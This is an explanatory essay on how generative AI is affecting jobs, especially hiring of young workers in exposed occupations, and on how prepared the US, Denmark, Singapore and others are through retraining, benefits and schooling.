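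Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three-fifths grew by about 10%. This left young people's employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%.

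Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but young people already in those jobs did not lose them more often than before. A fall in hiring can do a lot of harm while total employment looks healthy. Suppose 1,000 people work in an occupation, 100 leave each year, and employers replace them with 60 newcomers and 40 experienced people. Employers then cut the number of newcomers to 40 a year but still hire 40 experienced people. Nobody is dismissed, and the occupation shrinks by only about 2% a year. But after four years, nearly everyone in it aged 22 to 25 comes from the smaller intakes, so it has about a third fewer workers of that age.

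Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned about 9% less at first and took around ten years to catch up.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, but not in those where they mostly use it as an aid, which supports AI as the cause. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) gives the rival explanation that high interest rates discouraged hiring. That explanation has become less convincing because the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

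Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only about 9 points once the researchers adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation with degrees. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, but the adjustment could also hide part of AI's effect, because the jobs AI can do are often graduate jobs. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and exposed occupations had diverged from others at times before ChatGPT was released.

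Danish researchers can separate AI from other causes more easily, because they know which employers use it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbot users had fared about the same in pay and hours as similar non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others.

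This is strong evidence that introducing chatbots did not lead Danish employers to hire fewer young people by the end of 2024. But employers may cut hiring before they adopt AI. According to Axios, one American IT services firm told the Federal Reserve that it had "paused hiring plans as it considered using AI instead". The Danish records also end before AI agents became capable.

Danish workers were adapting in the meantime. At workplaces that promoted AI, about 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the pay of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' pay. Those who switched may already have been more ambitious, and there were too few of them to affect average pay.

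### Why unemployment has hardly moved

American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, a rate the Federal Reserve associates with full employment. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had not materially raised it, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fortune*. McCrory found that unemployment had not risen relative to other workers among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude is used to automate. He attributes this to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities. Every occupation in the government's database includes tasks that Claude does not handle, and Claude still needs people to direct it and catch its mistakes. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of McCrory's essay, adds that workers were not changing occupations faster than before.

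Partial automation protects jobs less than this suggests. If AI does 30% of a ten-person team's work, seven people can do the rest, even though AI can't do anyone's whole job. All ten keep their jobs only if customers order more as the work gets cheaper. Amodei, McCrory's chief executive, suggested in May that this might happen, but argued in June that lasting job loss could be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

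In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) does find an effect on unemployment, which has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers, because people are taking longer to find new jobs. Kaymak and McCrory may disagree because Kaymak measures exposure by what AI can do, while McCrory measures it by what people automate with Claude.

Workers in occupations exposed to AI account for only part of the wider slowdown in job-finding. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) examines how quickly Americans left unemployment between July 2023 and March 2026. The rate fell most for people with steady work histories in exposed occupations, but they are a small share of the unemployed, so they account for at most a third of the overall fall. People in less exposed occupations account for about half. Retraining aimed at workers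 displaced by AI would therefore miss many people struggling to find work. The exact split is uncertain because the study ranks occupations by an exposure score from 2020, before ChatGPT.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sudden rise in unemployment among the graduates of 2026 either. They looked at June to August, when recent graduates' unemployment is usually almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. It did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they counted graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one. Still, new graduates were already having a hard time, with unemployment at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR, a Stanford research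 institute.

These findings are compatible with a large fall in entry-level hiring, because a graduate who hoped to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed. In ADP's records, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because jobs in occupations less exposed to AI made up for most of the losses. Much of the harm may be in the kind of work young people get.

Benefit claims are another poor guide to this harm. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) publish monthly figures on unemployment insurance claims by AI exposure. They found no statewide surge up to May 2026, though claims had risen among graduates in exposed occupations and in the San Francisco Bay Area. The tracker could reveal a wave of layoffs early, but it would probably miss a hiring freeze because people who have never had a job usually can't claim.

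Most experienced workers therefore still have time to prepare. Young people entering exposed occupations have less, and some have probably already lost out.

### Retraining places

The number of people a country can help is a better measure of preparation than its plans, which are easy to announce. In the year to June 2025, the main US federal programme for dislocated workers, most of whom have been laid off, served 187,108 people and trained 37,119 of them, according to the Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2024 Participants Served Among Core WIOA Programs*. The department's *PY 2024 Annual Narrative* reports that the number of people in training fell slightly that year, both in this programme and in the ones for other adults and young people. Yet the total number of people using federal employment services rose by 3.2%.

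Most people who lose a job find another without a government course, but judging by these numbers, the public system is small for those who do need one. The American Enterprise Institute's *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy* (2025) describes American workforce programmes as underfunded, backward-looking and poorly matched to local needs. In May 2026, SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) still listed training pipelines and data systems among the things Americans had to build.

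More training places would help only if the training works. About 69% of people who left the dislocated-worker programme had a job two quarters later, compared with 67% of people who used a much larger job-search service. Neither figure shows how many would have found work without that help. A large randomised evaluation of the programme's predecessor found that individual help from staff raised earnings, but that also offering money for training did not clearly raise them further within thirty months.

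Other kinds of training have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of programmes that prepare low-paid workers for jobs in particular industries, and found earnings gains of 12% to 34%. These programmes screen applicants, so they might achieve less if they took everyone. Ben Hyman, one of the researchers behind the California tracker, studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for retraining after people lost jobs to imports. Workers who got this help earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who did not, although their advantage faded. Congress let the programme lapse for new applicants in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release.

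### Benefits, schools and laws

American unemployment insurance usually lasts up to 26 weeks, and less in some states. It requires a recent work record, so it does little for people looking for their first job, who seem to be the group AI has affected most. The rules have stayed much the same while the main difficulty has shifted from losing a job to getting a first one, which is an example of policy drift.

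Danish employers can dismiss people about as easily as American ones, but Danish workers get far more help. Insured workers can claim unemployment benefits for up to two years, and new graduates can claim them without having worked. Denmark spends well over 1% of its national income on employment services, training and subsidised jobs, while the United States spends about 0.1%. But this extra protection is mainly the work of earlier governments, which built the system long before ChatGPT. In 2023, Denmark cut the time that graduates can claim from two years to one.

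Singapore has added more support for workers since 2022. In 2024 it gave every citizen aged 40 or over an extra S$4,000 (about US$3,000) to spend on training. In 2025 it introduced a monthly allowance for people on long full-time courses and began paying people who lose their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months. More than half a million people took subsidised training in 2024, in a country with fewer than three million resident workers. Many of them had jobs and were taking short courses, so the figure doesn't show how many displaced workers Singapore could retrain. But the courses, subsidies and payment systems exist and could serve more displaced workers.

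In 2025, *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, from the think-tank CFG, urged the European Union to test whether benefit, retraining, education and tax systems could cope if half of all knowledge work became automatable within three to five years. Such a test would be cheap and could find weak points early, but it would not add any training places.

Schools and universities are slow to change because their students take years to graduate. Someone who began a four-year degree in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, finished in 2026. If a university approves a new degree now and opens it in 2028, its first graduates will look for work in 2032. Estonia has moved faster by bringing AI into secondary schools and training teachers to use it. That may teach pupils to work with AI, but it won't create entry-level jobs. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI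 Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* argues that higher education no longer protects young Americans from unemployment as well as it did, whether or not AI is the reason.

Legislators have done more to regulate how employers use AI than to help the workers it displaces. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in hiring since January 2026. Since 2025, New York has asked firms whether automation is a reason for their mass layoffs, which could help officials notice a problem. The most practical American change may be a 2025 law that lets federal student grants pay for job-training courses as short as eight weeks, starting in July 2026. The law is too new to judge, and its value will depend on whether colleges offer courses that lead to jobs.

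### Which workers could change jobs

Workers in exposed occupations differ in the help they need. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) rate 356 occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. According to Brookings, the rating combines workers' savings, their age, how many opportunities they have nearby and how easily their skills transfer.

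Of the 37.1 million Americans in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations whose workers have an above-average capacity to cope with losing their jobs. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, have little such capacity. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 86% of these 6.1 million are women.

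At its current rate, the federal programme for dislocated workers would take about 164 years to train all 6.1 million. Most will never need training, but if one in ten needed it over the next five years, the programme would have to more than triple in size just to train them.

The ratings could be too optimistic about the other 26.5 million. They are averages for whole occupations, but in Sweden the lowest-paid workers within each shrinking occupation lost the most. A paralegal who could easily become an insurance clerk is less secure if insurers are automating too. The ratings also leave out people looking for a first job, since they have no occupation yet.

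Lists of vulnerable jobs also have a poor record. Anthropic points to a well-known attempt to identify jobs that could move abroad, which listed about a quarter of American jobs. Ten years later, employment in most of them had grown healthily. Governments would therefore be unwise to retrain 6.1 million people in advance. They could instead have courses and income support ready where these people live.

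### Whether normal turnover makes preparation unnecessary

Rob Atkinson, president of the technology think-tank ITIF, thinks the danger to jobs is exaggerated. He argues that even if AI eliminated half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in five years, the loss would equal only about six weeks of normal labour-market turnover. American employers hire roughly five million people a month, so six weeks of hiring is about seven million jobs. Losing that many over five years would mean losing 1.4 million a year, compared with about 60 million hires a year.

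Turnover helps by letting employers shrink without dismissing anyone, as banks did with tellers, and by giving people who lose a job many vacancies to apply for. But most turnover consists of people moving between existing jobs. A receptionist who leaves a hotel to work at a clinic frees up a job for someone else, whereas a receptionist replaced by AI does not. Job losses that are small relative to turnover can therefore still add up. If 100 people in an office with 100 desks all swap desks every year, and two desks are removed each year, ten people have no desk after five years.

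Those ten need new jobs. The economy creates jobs every year, but they only help displaced workers who can do them and live near them. By a common estimate, competition from Chinese imports eliminated around two million US jobs, which is less than two weeks of turnover by Atkinson's method. But some of the affected towns had still not recovered in 2019.

Turnover has also slowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022 in exposed and unexposed jobs alike. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that in most age and education groups, people out of work for six months or more make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic, although the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025. Together with the longer job searches that Kaymak found, this means displaced workers can rely less on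 turnover to find new jobs than they could when employers were hiring freely.

### Preparations that take years

Tawil (2026) argues in *The AI Labor Debate* that governments don't need to know who is right about AI and jobs before they act. He recommends collecting better data and running trials of applied training and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. These steps would be useful whether AI displaces people quickly, slowly or hardly at all. They also take time to set up, as do larger changes to education and tax.

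| Measure | Why it takes years | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Data linking AI to jobs and pay | Researchers need surveys and access to official records | Under way in Denmark and California |
| More retraining | Colleges need teachers, tested courses and employers who will hire | Expanded in Singapore; American numbers fell slightly in 2024–25 |
| Wage insurance | Legislators have to fund it and officials have to test it | Proposed for AI; the US let a small scheme for older workers lapse in 2022 |
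| Income support for new graduates | It needs new rules and funding | Available in Denmark, but for less time since 2023 |
| New school and degree courses | Teachers need training and students take years to finish | Begun in Estonian schools |
| Taxes that rely less on wages | Governments have to replace a major source of revenue | Mostly proposals |

Measurement has advanced furthest, partly because it is cheap and few people oppose it. Governments can use it to judge when to act, but a government without training courses or payment systems would still have to build them then. American states had this problem in 2020, when many of their unemployment insurance computers were too old to calculate a new benefit as a share of each worker's pay, so Congress gave every claimant the same extra $600 a week.

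A trial of wage insurance that began in 2027 might have useful results by 2030. That would be early enough to help most clerical workers if AI spreads through offices as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Amodei forecasts that half of entry-level office jobs could be disrupted by early 2031, which would leave about a year to turn the trial into a national programme.
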